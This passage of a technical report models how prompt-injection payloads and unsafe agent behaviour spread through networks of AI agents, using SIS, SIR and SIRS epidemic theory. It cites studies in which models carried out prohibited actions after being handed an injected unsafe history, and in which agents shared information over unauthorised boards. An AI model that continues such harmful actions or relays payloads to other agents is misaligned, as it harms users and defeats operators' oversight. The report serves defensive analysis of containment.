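Under SIS, resetting most of the infected agents wouldn't be enough to end the infection. *AgentWorm* projects that with Kimi-K2.5 at 50% cleanup, 37% of agents are infected in the long run. If operators reset nine-tenths of the infected agents at once, infection would return to half that level in about five cycles. If cleaned agents became immune from then on, the infection would fade out, because the remaining infected agents would find too few susceptible ones. Both results are this report's own calculations.

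*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates the probability that a chain of infections that has reached one hop will continue to the next, which ranges from 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This figure describes the whole chain, which several infected assistants may each have had several chances to extend, so it can't be used in the rule as the probability of transmission at a single meeting.

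### The Tencent model

Wu and colleagues at Tencent wrote their paper in response to incidents in which OpenAI agents shared information through unauthorised message boards. They ask how unsafe behaviour that few agents would invent could spread to many. In their model, an unsafe course of action spreads when one agent starts it and another reads about it and continues it. The infection is in an agent's context during a session, so it doesn't need persistent memory.

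Each session is in one of four states. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has received unsafe material but hasn't acted on it. An infected session acts on the material and can pass it on. A recovered session has returned to normal or been isolated or reset. Recovered sessions can become susceptible again.

This model is close to SIRS with a latent state, but the paper gives no rate ω for the return to susceptibility, so the model has a threshold but doesn't forecast the endemic level. Its recovered state also combines quarantined sessions, which can't catch the infection while isolated, with corrected sessions, which perhaps can.

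To allow for agents that run different language models, the paper uses a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the mean number of type-b sessions that one infected type-a session infects before it recovers. In the notation used here,

K(b, a) = β(a→b)·k(a→b)/γ(a),

where k(a→b) is the number of type-b contacts that a type-a session has. R0 is the spectral radius of this matrix, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It is the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of types has settled.

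A simple average over agent types can be misleading, as a small example shows (all values calculated here). Suppose an infected agent of type A infects 1.5 other A agents and 0.2 B agents, while an infected B agent infects 0.2 A agents and 0.1 B agents. The average number of new infections over the two types is exactly 1, which suggests an outbreak at the threshold, but the spectral radius is 1.53. After a few generations, about 88% of newly infected agents are of type A, so the infection grows almost as fast as it would among A agents alone. A forecast based on an average success rate across language models could miss this growth. With only one type of agent, the matrix has a single entry, and the condition R0 > 1 reduces to the 1/p rule.

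In the model, a session can also become infected without contact, when an agent comes up with an unsafe strategy on its own. Keeping R0 below 1 therefore limits the size of each outbreak but does not prevent new ones. For a single type of agent, each such case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R0) infected sessions, including the first. That is 2 sessions if R0 is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9 (calculated here from the paper's formula).

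### Susceptibility in RogueHandoff-20

Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested one part of this model, the probability that an exposed agent adopts the unsafe behaviour. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios drawn from work such as incident response, software releases and medical communication. They gave each AI model every scenario as a normal task, as a direct harmful request, and as a task already under way in which an earlier agent had been pursuing the harmful goal.

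A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote these unsafe histories. Each ended with a harmful action that the earlier agent had proposed but not carried out. The tested model received the history as if it were its own earlier work and was told only to continue. A protected log recorded whether it carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
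|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Models that almost never did harm on normal tasks often did so after an unsafe history, and three of the four were much more likely to continue a harmful task than to accept the same request when asked directly. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, one per scenario. According to the paper, zero harmful outcomes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%, so the results don't show how rarely agents start such behaviour on their own.

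The experiment shows that agents are susceptible, but it doesn't show a cascade, because the researchers inserted every history themselves and no tested agent passed one on to another. The harm rates of 40–95% don't measure transmission, since an agent that carries out a harmful action doesn't necessarily transmit it. Putting those rates into the 1/p rule would therefore give an unreliable threshold of between one and three contacts. The researchers also measured neither contact rates nor recovery rates.

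The remaining runs can't be counted as recoveries either. In a follow-up test with shortened histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm in 60 runs, but it completed none of the tasks safely. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended without a resolution. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 (of 60) shortened histories that contained a complete proposed action. If this pattern holds more widely, unsafe behaviour would spread less easily when agents pass on loose summaries of their work.

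In a separate audit, researchers looked for routes such histories could travel. In one widely used evaluation tool, two containers meant for separate tasks could exchange data over a shared default network. The researchers supplied the address and used no language model, so the test shows that a route existed but not that agents would find it.

### One outbreak under three models

*AgentWorm*'s figures for Kimi-K2.5 can be used to compare SIS, SIR and SIRS directly. With five peers per cycle, a success rate of 0.40 and 50% cleanup, the rates are βk = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and γ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so

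R0 = ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.585.

SIRS also includes a rate of immunity loss, ω, which is 0.05 in this example, based on an assumed average immunity of 20 cycles. This value is illustrative because no study has measured ω for deployed agents. All results in this example are this report's own calculations.

- **SIS:** the endemic level is 1 − 1/1.585, or about 37%.
- **SIRS:** the endemic level is 0.37 × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.693), or about 2.5%.
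- **SIR:** the final size solves r = 1 − exp(−1.585·r), which gives about 63% ever infected and none infected at the end.

In a population of 40,000, about 14,800 agents are infected at any time under SIS and about 1,000 under SIRS. The table also shows the same calculation for 5% cleanup, where R0 is 21.4.

| | 50% cleanup per cycle | 5% cleanup per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| SIS: infected in the long run | 37% | 95% |
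| SIRS: infected in the long run | 2.5% | 47% |
| SIR: infected in the long run | 0% | 0% |
| SIR: infected at the peak | 8% | 81% |
| SIR: ever infected | 63% | Almost 100% |

At 50% cleanup, all three models forecast about 57 infected agents after ten cycles if the outbreak starts with one agent and follows the smooth equations. By cycle 24, the SIR outbreak is peaking at 8%, while SIS has reached about 20% and is still rising. SIR falls to one infected agent around cycle 56. SIRS has a first wave of about 9%, falls to about 1.2% near cycle 45, and then rises towards 2.5%. That low point is still nearly 500 infected agents, so the infection is unlikely to die out by chance in a population of this size.

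Some of *AgentWorm*'s conclusions hold in all three models. At either cleanup rate, the payload can cause a large outbreak that eventually infects more than half of the agents. At 5% cleanup, the share of agents infected at once peaks above 80%. At that rate, even the SIR outbreak takes more than 200 cycles to clear, because each infection lasts about 20 cycles. The chance that a single introduction dies out early is the same in all three models, about 63% at the faster cleanup rate and 5% at the slower one.

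The conclusion that infection stays at a high level holds only if cleaned agents become susceptible again, which is plausible if operators just restore the default files. If they also switch on the sandbox, which blocked this payload completely in tests, SIR is the better model while the sandbox stays on.

The benefit of faster cleanup also depends on the model. Raising cleanup from 5% to 50% per cycle cuts the long-run infected share by a factor of about 2.6 under SIS and 19 under SIRS. So *AgentWorm* is pessimistic about cleanup partly because it assumes that cleanup gives no immunity. The difference between the models depends on ω, which sets how long immunity lasts. At 50% cleanup, the long-run infected share under SIRS is about 8% if immunity lasts 5 cycles and 0.5% if it lasts 100.

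### How well the curves fit

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted both SIS and SIR to the spread of alarm among agents in a simulated evacuation. SIS fitted better, with a typical error of 0.076 in the share of alarmed agents, compared with 0.128 for SIR. But neither model could reproduce both phases of the observed curve with one pair of β and γ values. Adding a threshold effect, in which exposures reinforce each other, didn't improve the SIS fit. Alarm is not a payload in memory, so the better fit for SIS is weak evidence of which model suits a self-replicating prompt.

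In the 30-assistant simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections grew roughly linearly, at about one new assistant every two time steps, because assistants could catch the payload only when users exchanged documents. The well-mixed equations instead predict that an outbreak accelerates at first. Switching between SIS, SIR and SIRS wouldn't correct this mismatch, because all three use the same term for new infections. A better forecast would need to represent who exchanges documents with whom, and when.

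## Why can the epidemic threshold vanish under SIS but not under SIR?

In a well-mixed population, SIS, SIR and SIRS have the same epidemic threshold. When agents keep the same contacts, however, an infection under SIS can return along the link it has just travelled, which is impossible under SIR because a recovered agent never catches the payload again. This difference matters most for hubs, and in a large network it can determine whether a threshold exists.

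### A shared assistant that its users keep reinfecting

The simplest network with a hub is a star, in which one node is linked to k others that aren't linked to each other. An example is a shared assistant that serves k agents and keeps one persistent memory for all of them. Suppose the payload can pass in either direction along each link at rate β, and operators clean each infected agent, including the assistant, at rate γ. Cleaning gives no immunity, so this is an SIS model.

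After the assistant has been infected for a while, a share λ/(1 + λ) of the agents it serves is infected too. When its operator wipes it, those agents still hold the payload. Each has a probability of λ/(1 + λ) of sending it back to the assistant before its own cleaning. The payload dies out only if none of them does. With m infected agents, the chance of this is

(1 + λ)^(−m).

The table gives values for λ = 0.1, where each infected agent has only a 9% chance of reinfecting the assistant (all calculated here).

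| Agents served | Infected when the operator wipes the assistant | Chance that the payload dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 400 | 36 | 1 in 31 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 2,000 | 182 | 1 in 34 million |

For small λ, m is close to λk, so the chance that the payload dies out after each wipe is roughly exp(−λ²k). Its survival time therefore grows exponentially with λ²k. One factor of λ comes from the number of agents the assistant infects, and the other from each agent's chance of infecting it back.

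Mathematicians have proved this growth and estimated its speed with increasing precision. *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions have critical value 0* (Chatterjee and Durrett, 2009) starts from a 2005 result by Berger and colleagues that an infection starting at the hub alone lasts at least exp(λ²k/10) infection periods, with a probability that approaches 1 as λ²k grows. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013) estimates about 2·exp(λ²k/4) by following the hub through cycles of recovery and reinfection. This estimate is low because it treats all the hub's neighbours as clean at the start of each cycle. *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees* (Huang and Durrett, 2018) sharpened the bounds, and *The Contact Process on Periodic Trees*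 (2019) gives the survival time as exp(λ²k), with a relative error in the exponent that shrinks as λ²k grows.

These formulas all give exponential growth, but their numbers differ widely. For 1,000 agents and λ = 0.1, they give about 3, 24 and 22,000 infection periods (calculated here). An operator can rely on the exponential growth but shouldn't use the earlier formulas to estimate how many days an infection will last.

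### Where the estimate 1/√k comes from

An infected assistant infects about λk agents before its operator cleans it, and each of those agents reinfects the assistant with probability about λ. One infection of the assistant therefore leads to about λ²k reinfections. This number equals 1 when λ = 1/√k, which is the usual estimate of the star's threshold.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, derive the same value from rate equations. Let x be the probability that the hub is infected and y the probability that any one of its neighbours is. Then

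change in x = −γ·x + βk·(1 − x)·y

change in y = −γ·y + β·(1 − y)·x.

Setting both changes to zero gives

x = (λ²k − 1)/(λ·(1 + λk)),

which is positive only if λ exceeds 1/√k. The threshold is therefore about 0.1 for an assistant that serves 100 agents and 0.01 for one that serves 10,000.

In a finite star, survival changes gradually around this value, as the first row of the earlier table shows. With 100 agents and λ = 0.1, the star is exactly at the estimated threshold, but the payload still has a good chance of surviving a wipe. Well below the threshold, it disappears quickly. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a proven upper limit on average survival time, which for 1,000 agents and λ = 0.02 is about 22 infection periods (calculated here).

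If the operator wipes the assistant at a separate rate γₕ, the estimated number of reinfections per infection becomes β²k/(γₕ·γ). In the example with 1,000 agents and λ = 0.1, this number is 10 when γₕ = γ. To clean the system by wiping only the assistant more often, the operator would have to bring the number below 1, which means wiping the assistant more than ten times as often as each agent (calculated here).

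Lasting protection for the assistant works much better. The agents have contact only with the assistant, so they can't reinfect each other. If 91 agents are infected when the operator cleans and protects the assistant, the last of them is clean after about five infection periods on average (calculated here). Taking the assistant offline until then would have the same effect.

A shared assistant is a hub in this sense only if the payload can pass in both directions between the assistant and the agents that use it, and from one agent to another through the assistant. If the assistant kept a separate memory for each agent, an infection from one of them would never reach the others. If it sent messages to the agents but never read their replies, they couldn't reinfect it.

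### From one hub to a whole network

In a larger network, the hub's neighbours have other contacts and can pass the payload on to them. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras describe the hub and its neighbours as a self-sustained source of infection for everyone else. In a power-law network, the largest hub grows with the network. For any fixed λ above zero, a large enough network therefore contains a hub whose degree k is large enough that λ exceeds 1/√k, so the SIS threshold tends to zero as the network grows.

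Physicists had widely believed that this happens only when the degree exponent τ is at most 3. Chatterjee and Durrett proved otherwise for random networks with τ > 3 in which every agent has at least three contacts. Suppose that all n agents are infected at the start. Then for every λ > 0 there is a positive share of agents, which doesn't depend on n, such that the infected share stays at or above it for at least

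exp(n^(1 − δ))

infection periods, where δ can be any positive number, however small. The probability that this holds approaches 1 as n grows. According to He and colleagues, a similar statement is known for outbreaks that start with a single random agent, which survive this long with some positive probability.

The proof uses every hub with at least n^ε contacts, where ε is a small positive number, because the infection around any single hub eventually ends. Each of these hubs keeps its neighbourhood infected for a time that grows exponentially with a power of n. If the infection around one hub ends, another hub can restart it, since no two are more than about log n links apart. Chatterjee and Durrett show that restarts happen faster than extinctions, so more than three-quarters of the hubs stay infected for a very long time.

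Boguñá and colleagues argued that hubs without direct links can keep each other infected, because the infection around a large hub lasts longer than it takes to reach another hub. Some physicists had doubted this, expecting the infection to remain near the hubs, where it would reach a shrinking share of a growing network. Each additional link in a chain multiplies the time an infection takes to pass along it by about 1 + 1/λ, which is 11 at λ = 0.1. But distances in these networks grow only as log n, so the time to get from one hub to another grows as a power of n. The infection around the largest hub lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the hub's degree and eventually exceeds any power of n. In simulations with τ = 3.5 and τ = 4, the thresholds agreed well with a calculation based on this mechanism.

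The argument for a vanishing threshold depends on short distances between nodes. In a network without long-range links, distances can increase faster than the largest hub's degree as the network grows, so the threshold can stay positive even if the degrees follow a power law. Separate teams of agents with few links between them might be closer to this case.

A vanishing threshold also doesn't imply a large outbreak. Chatterjee and Durrett show that, for small λ, the endemic level falls roughly as λ raised to a power between τ − 1 and 2τ − 3. For τ = 3.5, halving λ would cut the endemic level by a factor of roughly 6 to 16 (calculated here). An exploit with a very low λ could therefore persist in a huge network while infecting a tiny share of it.

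### SIR as percolation

Under SIR, an agent that infects a contact can't catch the payload back from it, so each link carries the infection at most once. Spread therefore depends on the probability T that an infected agent transmits along a given link before it recovers.

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) used this to turn the epidemic into a percolation problem, in which each link in the network is kept with probability T and deleted otherwise. The outbreak consists of all the agents that can be reached from the first infected one along the remaining links. It can become large only if those links connect a substantial share of the network.

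To find the threshold, follow a random link to the agent at its end. An agent with k contacts is k times as likely to be there as an agent with one, and it has k − 1 other links along which to pass the infection on. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of its square, the average number of other links is (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩. Each transmits with probability T, so the infection spreads if T exceeds

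T_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

Converting T to λ requires an assumption about how long infections last. If operators find infected agents at random times at a constant rate γ, infectious periods are exponentially distributed and

T = λ/(1 + λ), so λ_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − 2⟨k⟩).

If every infection lasts exactly 1/γ, as when a filter deletes memory entries at a fixed age, then

T = 1 − exp(−λ), so λ_c = ln[(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/(⟨k²⟩ − 2⟨k⟩)].

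At λ = 1, T is 50% with random cleaning times and 63% with a fixed period. Random times lower T because some agents are cleaned very early, and the extra time in long infections is partly spent on contacts that are already infected.

The next table compares two networks with an average of five contacts per agent (calculated here from these formulas).

| Network | T_c | λ_c, random cleaning times | λ_c, fixed period |
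|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has 5 contacts | 25% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 99% of agents have 4 contacts, 1% have 104 | 4.2% | 0.044 | 0.043 |

Hubs therefore make SIR outbreaks much easier too. But each hub contributes only once, and ⟨k²⟩ already includes that contribution. If ⟨k²⟩ stays finite as the network grows, the threshold stays above zero.

The difference from SIS is even clearer on a star. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras calculate in *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks* (2011) that an SIR outbreak starting at a random agent infects an average share of λ² + (1 + 2λ)/k. At λ = 0.1, this is about 1.1% of 1,000 agents and 1.0% of a million (calculated here). A larger hub reaches more agents in total but doesn't lower the λ needed to infect a given share of them.

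Newman's original claim was slightly too strong. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, point out that transmissions from the same agent aren't independent when infectious periods vary, because an agent that stays infected for a long time is likely to infect many contacts. Suppose every agent has two contacts, and half of infected agents recover at once while the rest stay infected long enough to infect both. The first agent then infects no one half the time, but percolation with T = 50% puts that probability at a quarter. Kenah and Robins show that the simpler percolation method still gives the right threshold and final size, but the wrong probability that an introduction causes a large outbreak.

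### The comparison by degree exponent

In a power-law network, the share of agents with k contacts falls as k^(−τ), so ⟨k²⟩ depends on the sum of k^(2 − τ) over all degrees. This sum grows without bound if τ is at most 3 and stays finite if τ is larger. The SIR threshold therefore vanishes only if τ is at most 3. He and colleagues report a proof that the SIS threshold vanishes in both ranges, because the proof applies to any random network of this kind whose degree distribution has a tail heavier than exponential.

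| Degree exponent | SIS threshold as the network grows | SIR threshold as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 < τ ≤ 3 | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |
| τ > 3 | Tends to zero | Stays positive |

The common claim that the threshold vanishes under SIS but not under SIR is therefore correct only for τ > 3. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that many real networks have exponents between 2 and 3. In those networks, permanent immunity after cleaning would still end each outbreak but would not restore a threshold in the large-network limit.

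This also limits Lloyd's explanation that findings differed because one model allowed reinfection. Reinfection affects how long a virus lasts in any network, but it only determines whether the threshold vanishes in networks with τ above 3.

Even where both thresholds vanish, one may vanish faster than the other. *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks* finds that the largest hub keeps an SIS infection going when τ is above 5/2, while a densely connected core of agents does so when τ is below 5/2. Under SIR, the core determines the threshold for every τ. At τ = 2.75, a largest hub with 100 times as many contacts would lower the SIS threshold by a factor of 10 and the SIR threshold by a factor of about 3 (calculated here from the paper's scaling formulas).

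These results are for networks with random links. The same paper also examined maps of the internet, where hubs tend to link to agents with few contacts, which weakens the core. On those maps, neither the hub nor the core alone explained when the infection took hold.

### Why mean-field methods hide the difference

Mean-field methods simplify an epidemic by replacing the exact states of an agent's contacts with averages or probabilities. One version keeps the actual network but assumes that the states of neighbouring agents are independent. For an agent a, it gives

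change in i_a = −γ·i_a + β·s_a·(sum of i over a's contacts),

where i_a and s_a are the probabilities that the agent is infected and susceptible. As in the well-mixed equations, the three models are identical while infection is rare, when one can set s_a to 1. Valdano, Poletto and Colizza (2015), in *Infection propagator approach to compute epidemic thresholds on temporal networks*, show that this kind of method therefore gives all three the same threshold. On a fixed network it is λ = 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere.

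For a star, Λ is √k, so the method gives a threshold of 1/√k for both SIS and SIR. This estimate is correct for SIS but wrong for SIR, because once the hub has infected a neighbour, the hub is either still infected or immune, and that neighbour can't infect it. Setting s_a to 1 keeps the hub susceptible in the equation, so the return infection is still included.

Another version groups agents by their number of contacts and ignores which agents they are linked to, as if every agent's contacts changed constantly. The threshold is then ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ for all three models. This version fails in the opposite way: an agent infected by a hub is unlikely to meet that hub again, so it leaves out the return infections that sustain an SIS outbreak on a star.

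For τ > 3, each method is therefore right about one model and wrong about the other.

| | SIS threshold, τ > 3 | SIR threshold, τ > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Method that keeps the network | Tends to zero | Tends to zero (wrong) |
| Method that groups agents by contacts | Stays positive (wrong) | Stays positive |
| Exact result | Tends to zero | Stays positive |

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested a claim that 1/Λ is the threshold for all epidemic models by simulating SIR on networks of three sizes with τ = 4.5. The formula predicted thresholds that fell from about 0.11 to about 0.06 as the networks grew. The simulations agreed much better with a constant threshold of about 0.31, which the method based on numbers of contacts gives after correcting for the link through which each infection arrived. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured that the threshold vanishes in any model that allows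 a lasting infection, which would include SIRS, but later researchers disputed this.

A third method confirms that the models differ because of return infections. *Comparison of theoretical approaches for epidemic processes with waning immunity in complex networks* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines equations in which an agent can't infect the contact that infected it. This rule suits SIR. Applied to SIS on a star, it makes the infection die out exponentially fast for every λ, even though the real process can survive for an exponentially long time.

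The formula 1/Λ isn't always right for SIS either. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras used it to argue that the SIS threshold also vanishes, very slowly, in networks whose links are placed completely at random, where few agents have far more contacts than average. But *Critical value asymptotics for the contact process on random graphs* (2019) cites a later proof that the threshold stays positive when the degree distribution has an exponential tail, and the tail in these random networks is even lighter. Huang and Durrett found that the formula describes how fast the threshold falls in power-law networks, but not in networks with stretched exponential degree distributions, whose tails are lighter than a power law's but heavier than an exponential's.

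The choice of method depends partly on how long agents' contacts last. A shared assistant with a stable list of users is close to a fixed star, so the agents it infected can reinfect it. On a public forum where agents meet different partners in every session, an agent can seldom send a payload back to its source. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras make the same point about human disease. When contacts change quickly, the method that ignores particular links becomes accurate, and the SIS threshold stays positive for τ > 3.

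## Does temporary immunity restore a finite threshold?

Temporary immunity does not restore a positive epidemic threshold in power-law networks with τ > 3. In April 2026, He and colleagues proved that however slowly immunity wears off, the threshold still tends to zero as the network grows. Under SIS, hubs remove the threshold because the agents around a hub keep reinfecting it. Temporary immunity interrupts this cycle, and for about ten years before the proof, the evidence suggested that it restored a positive threshold.

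### What happens while a hub is immune

Under SIS, the k agents that the shared assistant serves can reinfect it as soon as its operator wipes it. If each wipe also leaves the assistant immune for a while, they can't reinfect it during that time. They have no contact with each other, so they can't reinfect each other either, and their own operators clean them one by one. If all of them are clean before the assistant's immunity ends, the payload is gone.

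Cleaning k infected agents takes about (ln k)/γ, because their number falls by a constant fraction per unit of time. The assistant's immunity outlasts this with probability

exp(−ω·(ln k)/γ) = k^(−ω/γ),

so the payload survives roughly k^(ω/γ) periods of immunity before one of them lasts too long. This is a power of k, whereas survival under SIS is exponential in k.

Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the survival time of the SIRS process via expansion*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. With time measured in infection periods, so that γ = 1, the average survival time on a star is at most

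(ln k + 2)·(4k^ω + 1)

once k is large enough. The bound doesn't depend on λ, since even a payload that always transmits can't infect an immune assistant.

Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras had already estimated the survival time itself in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015), and their simulations confirmed that it grows as k^(ω/γ). The table applies their formulas to λ = 0.1 and immunity that lasts, on average, as long as an infection. All values were calculated for this report and are in infection periods.

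| Agents served | Survival under SIS | Survival under SIRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 490 million | 54 |
| 10,000 | about 10^43 | 270 |

Doubling the number of agents squares the survival time under SIS but only doubles it under SIRS. The SIRS values are probably slightly too high, because the formula leaves out immunity among the agents that the assistant serves.

### The case for a finite threshold

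A hub that soon loses the infection could still help to sustain an outbreak if it infects another hub first. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared how long the infection lasts around a hub with how long it takes to reach the next one. For τ > 3, the largest hubs in a network of n agents have about n^(1/(τ − 1)) contacts, so under SIRS the infection around them lasts for a time that grows as

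n^((ω/γ)/(τ − 1)).

The time it takes to reach another large hub grows as

n^(b·(τ − 3)/(τ − 1)), where b = ln(1 + 1/λ)/ln(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1).

Under SIS, the time an infection survives around a hub grows exponentially with the hub's degree, so in a large network it always exceeds the time the infection needs to reach the next hub. Under SIRS, both times are powers of the network size n, and b, the exponent for the time to reach the next hub, rises without limit as the infection rate λ falls. When λ is low enough, the infection around each hub ends before it can reach the next.

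For example, take τ = 3.5, at least three contacts per agent, and immunity that lasts as long as an infection. The infection around the largest hubs lasts for a time that grows as n^0.4. At λ = 0.1, the time to reach another hub grows only as n^0.25, so the hubs can keep each other infected. They can't at λ = 0.01, because that time grows as n^0.49, faster than the infection's lifetime (calculated here). Ferreira and colleagues concluded that an outbreak at low λ would need the whole network to sustain it, and that the threshold is therefore positive. For τ < 3, the time to reach another hub doesn't grow with n, so they expected the threshold to vanish under SIRS as well.

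Their simulations seemed to support this. On random networks with τ = 3.5 and τ = 4, the SIRS threshold stopped falling as the networks grew, provided immunity lasted long enough. At τ = 4, it levelled off even when immunity lasted only as long as an infection. With shorter immunity, the threshold was still falling in the largest networks they could simulate, but they expected it to level off at larger sizes.

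They also simulated SIRS on two real networks. Gowalla, a location-based social network, has a degree exponent of about 2.4, and its threshold was close to 0.006 whatever the duration of immunity. A network of products bought together on Amazon has an exponent of about 3.5, and its threshold fell towards the SIS prediction of 0.042 as immunity became shorter. These results fit the argument, but a network of fixed size can't show whether the threshold would vanish in a larger one.

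It was reasonable to trust the simulations over mean-field methods, which had predicted that immunity does not change the threshold. As the previous section showed, that prediction is wrong for SIR on networks with τ > 3.

Silva and colleagues (2022) compared two more refined methods with simulations in which immunity lasted at least as long as an infection. The pair method tracks the joint state of each pair of linked agents. The message-passing method, described in the previous section, assumes that an agent can't infect the contact that infected it. For τ > 3, the simulated threshold appeared to stay positive, as the message-passing method predicted, while the pair method predicted that it would vanish.

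The pair method also had a known flaw. On a star it gives a threshold of

λ = √(2(ω + γ)/(ωk)),

which is 0.02 for a hub with 10,000 contacts and ω = γ (calculated here). Above this value it predicts a lasting infection, although a lone star can't sustain one for long under SIRS. Its vanishing threshold therefore looked like an artefact. On a star, the message-passing method errs in the opposite direction. In the simulations, infection was more concentrated around hubs than the message-passing method predicted and less concentrated than the pair method predicted.

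### Signs that connected hubs might matter

Immunity is much less of an obstacle in densely connected networks. Friedrich and colleagues studied expanders, which are networks with many links between any two large groups of agents. If every agent has about d contacts, and d increases with the size of the network, a SIRS infection survives exponentially long whenever λ is above 1/d by a constant factor, which is almost the same threshold as for SIS. An immune agent doesn't stop the infection, because the infection has many other routes. Adding links to a star must eventually change survival from polynomial to exponential, but Friedrich and colleagues didn't know how many links it takes. They suggested studying several connected stars next.

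Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of bridging nodes on the epidemic activation mechanisms*, found that indirect connections between hubs can be enough to eliminate the SIRS threshold. They assumed a positive threshold for τ > 3, then added many agents with only two contacts each. When these agents attached to others with a probability proportional to the square of the other agent's number of contacts, pairs of hubs shared many of them and the threshold vanished. Presumably one hub can keep the shared contacts infected while the other is immune.

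This experiment didn't refute the earlier claim, because the extra links also changed the degree distribution. In a network that starts with τ = 3.5, these links lower τ to 2.25, where researchers already expected the SIRS threshold to vanish. But the experiment suggested that an infection's survival at a hub depends on the hub's connections to other hubs, which calculations for an isolated star network leave out.

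### What He and colleagues proved

He and colleagues consider networks in which agents have at least three contacts, their numbers of contacts follow a power law with any exponent τ > 2, and links join them at random. Suppose that all n agents are infected at the start. For every λ > 0, every ω > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the infection lasts at least

exp(n^(1 − δ))

infection periods, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. This is the same survival time that Chatterjee and Durrett proved for SIS.

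A second theorem covers an outbreak that starts when one randomly chosen agent becomes infected. For large n, the infection lasts just as long with at least some positive probability that doesn't depend on n or on which other agents are susceptible, infected or immune at the start. The probability may not approach 1 as n grows, because the first agent may recover before it infects anyone. But it does approach 1 if that agent is a hub with at least n^ε contacts, for any fixed ε > 0.

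Both results also hold under weaker transmission, where a susceptible agent with a hundred infected contacts catches the payload no faster than an agent with one. The payload can therefore survive for a long time even if exposures from several infected contacts don't add up.

The theorems are about how long an infection lasts. They don't guarantee that a fixed share of agents stays infected throughout, which Chatterjee and Durrett proved for SIS. Silva and colleagues define the threshold by whether an outbreak can reach such a share, so their claim differs slightly from the one He and colleagues disproved. However, the theorems rule out a positive value of λ below which SIRS always dies out in polynomial time. The pair method's prediction that this threshold vanishes was therefore correct, although its prediction for lone stars was wrong.

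### A hub whose neighbours are also hubs

The proof relies on a structure that He and colleagues call a hierarchical star, in which a central hub has k neighbours and each neighbour has k further contacts of its own. In a network of AI agents, the central hub could be a shared service that exchanges messages with k team assistants, each serving k agents.

On its own, each smaller hub behaves like the shared assistant above. While it is immune, its contacts gradually recover, but if it has many, some usually stay infected long enough to reinfect it. Suppose a hub has a million infected contacts and immunity lasts one infection period on average. After 3.5 infection periods, about 30,000 contacts are still infected, while the hub has only a 3% chance of still being immune (calculated here). The infection around a smaller hub therefore survives many periods of immunity, lasting for a time that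 grows as a power of k.

The infection lasts much longer in the structure as a whole because the smaller hubs lose it independently of each other. If it dies out around one, the others can restart it there through the central hub. The central hub is sometimes immune, but the infection around a smaller hub usually lasts long enough to reach the central hub after that immunity ends.

The infection ends only if all the active smaller hubs lose it before any can restart the others. He and colleagues count the active smaller hubs at regular intervals and show that, within a certain range, their number rises much more often than it falls. The chance that it drops to the bottom of the range before reaching the top is exponentially small in the number of active hubs. The infection therefore lasts for a time exponential in a power of k, although no single hub can sustain it that long.

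The proof then applies the same reasoning to the whole network. A large power-law network almost certainly contains at least n^(1 − δ) hierarchical stars that have no agents in common. The distance between any two of them is at most a constant times log n links. To cross one link within one infection period, the infection needs the sender to stay infected, and the receiver to lose any immunity, catch the payload and keep it. With time again in infection periods, the probability of this is at least

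e^(−2)·(1 − e^(−λ/2))·(1 − e^(−ω/2)),

which is about 2% for λ = ω = 1. By this estimate, one attempt to cross ten links succeeds about twice in 10^17 (both calculated here).

The infection can spread between hierarchical stars despite such poor odds because an active star, like a large hub under SIS, stays active far longer than the infection needs to reach the next one. Active stars therefore restart inactive ones, and the infection dies out only if nearly all of the n^(1 − δ) stars fail at about the same time. This gives the survival time of exp(n^(1 − δ)).

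If only one agent is infected at first, the infection has to reach a large hub. There is a fixed number M such that an infected agent with at least M contacts is likely to be the centre of a small hierarchical star. With positive probability, this star stays active long enough to infect an agent with at least M² contacts, which can in turn infect one with at least M³, and so on. The chance of failure shrinks so quickly with each step that the probability of reaching a large hub does not fall to zero as the network grows.

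### Why an extra infection can protect other agents

Under SIS, an extra link or infected agent can only help an outbreak survive, a property mathematicians call attractiveness. An infection that lasts a long time on part of a network therefore lasts at least as long on the whole network. This let Chatterjee and Durrett study stars separately and apply the result to the full network.

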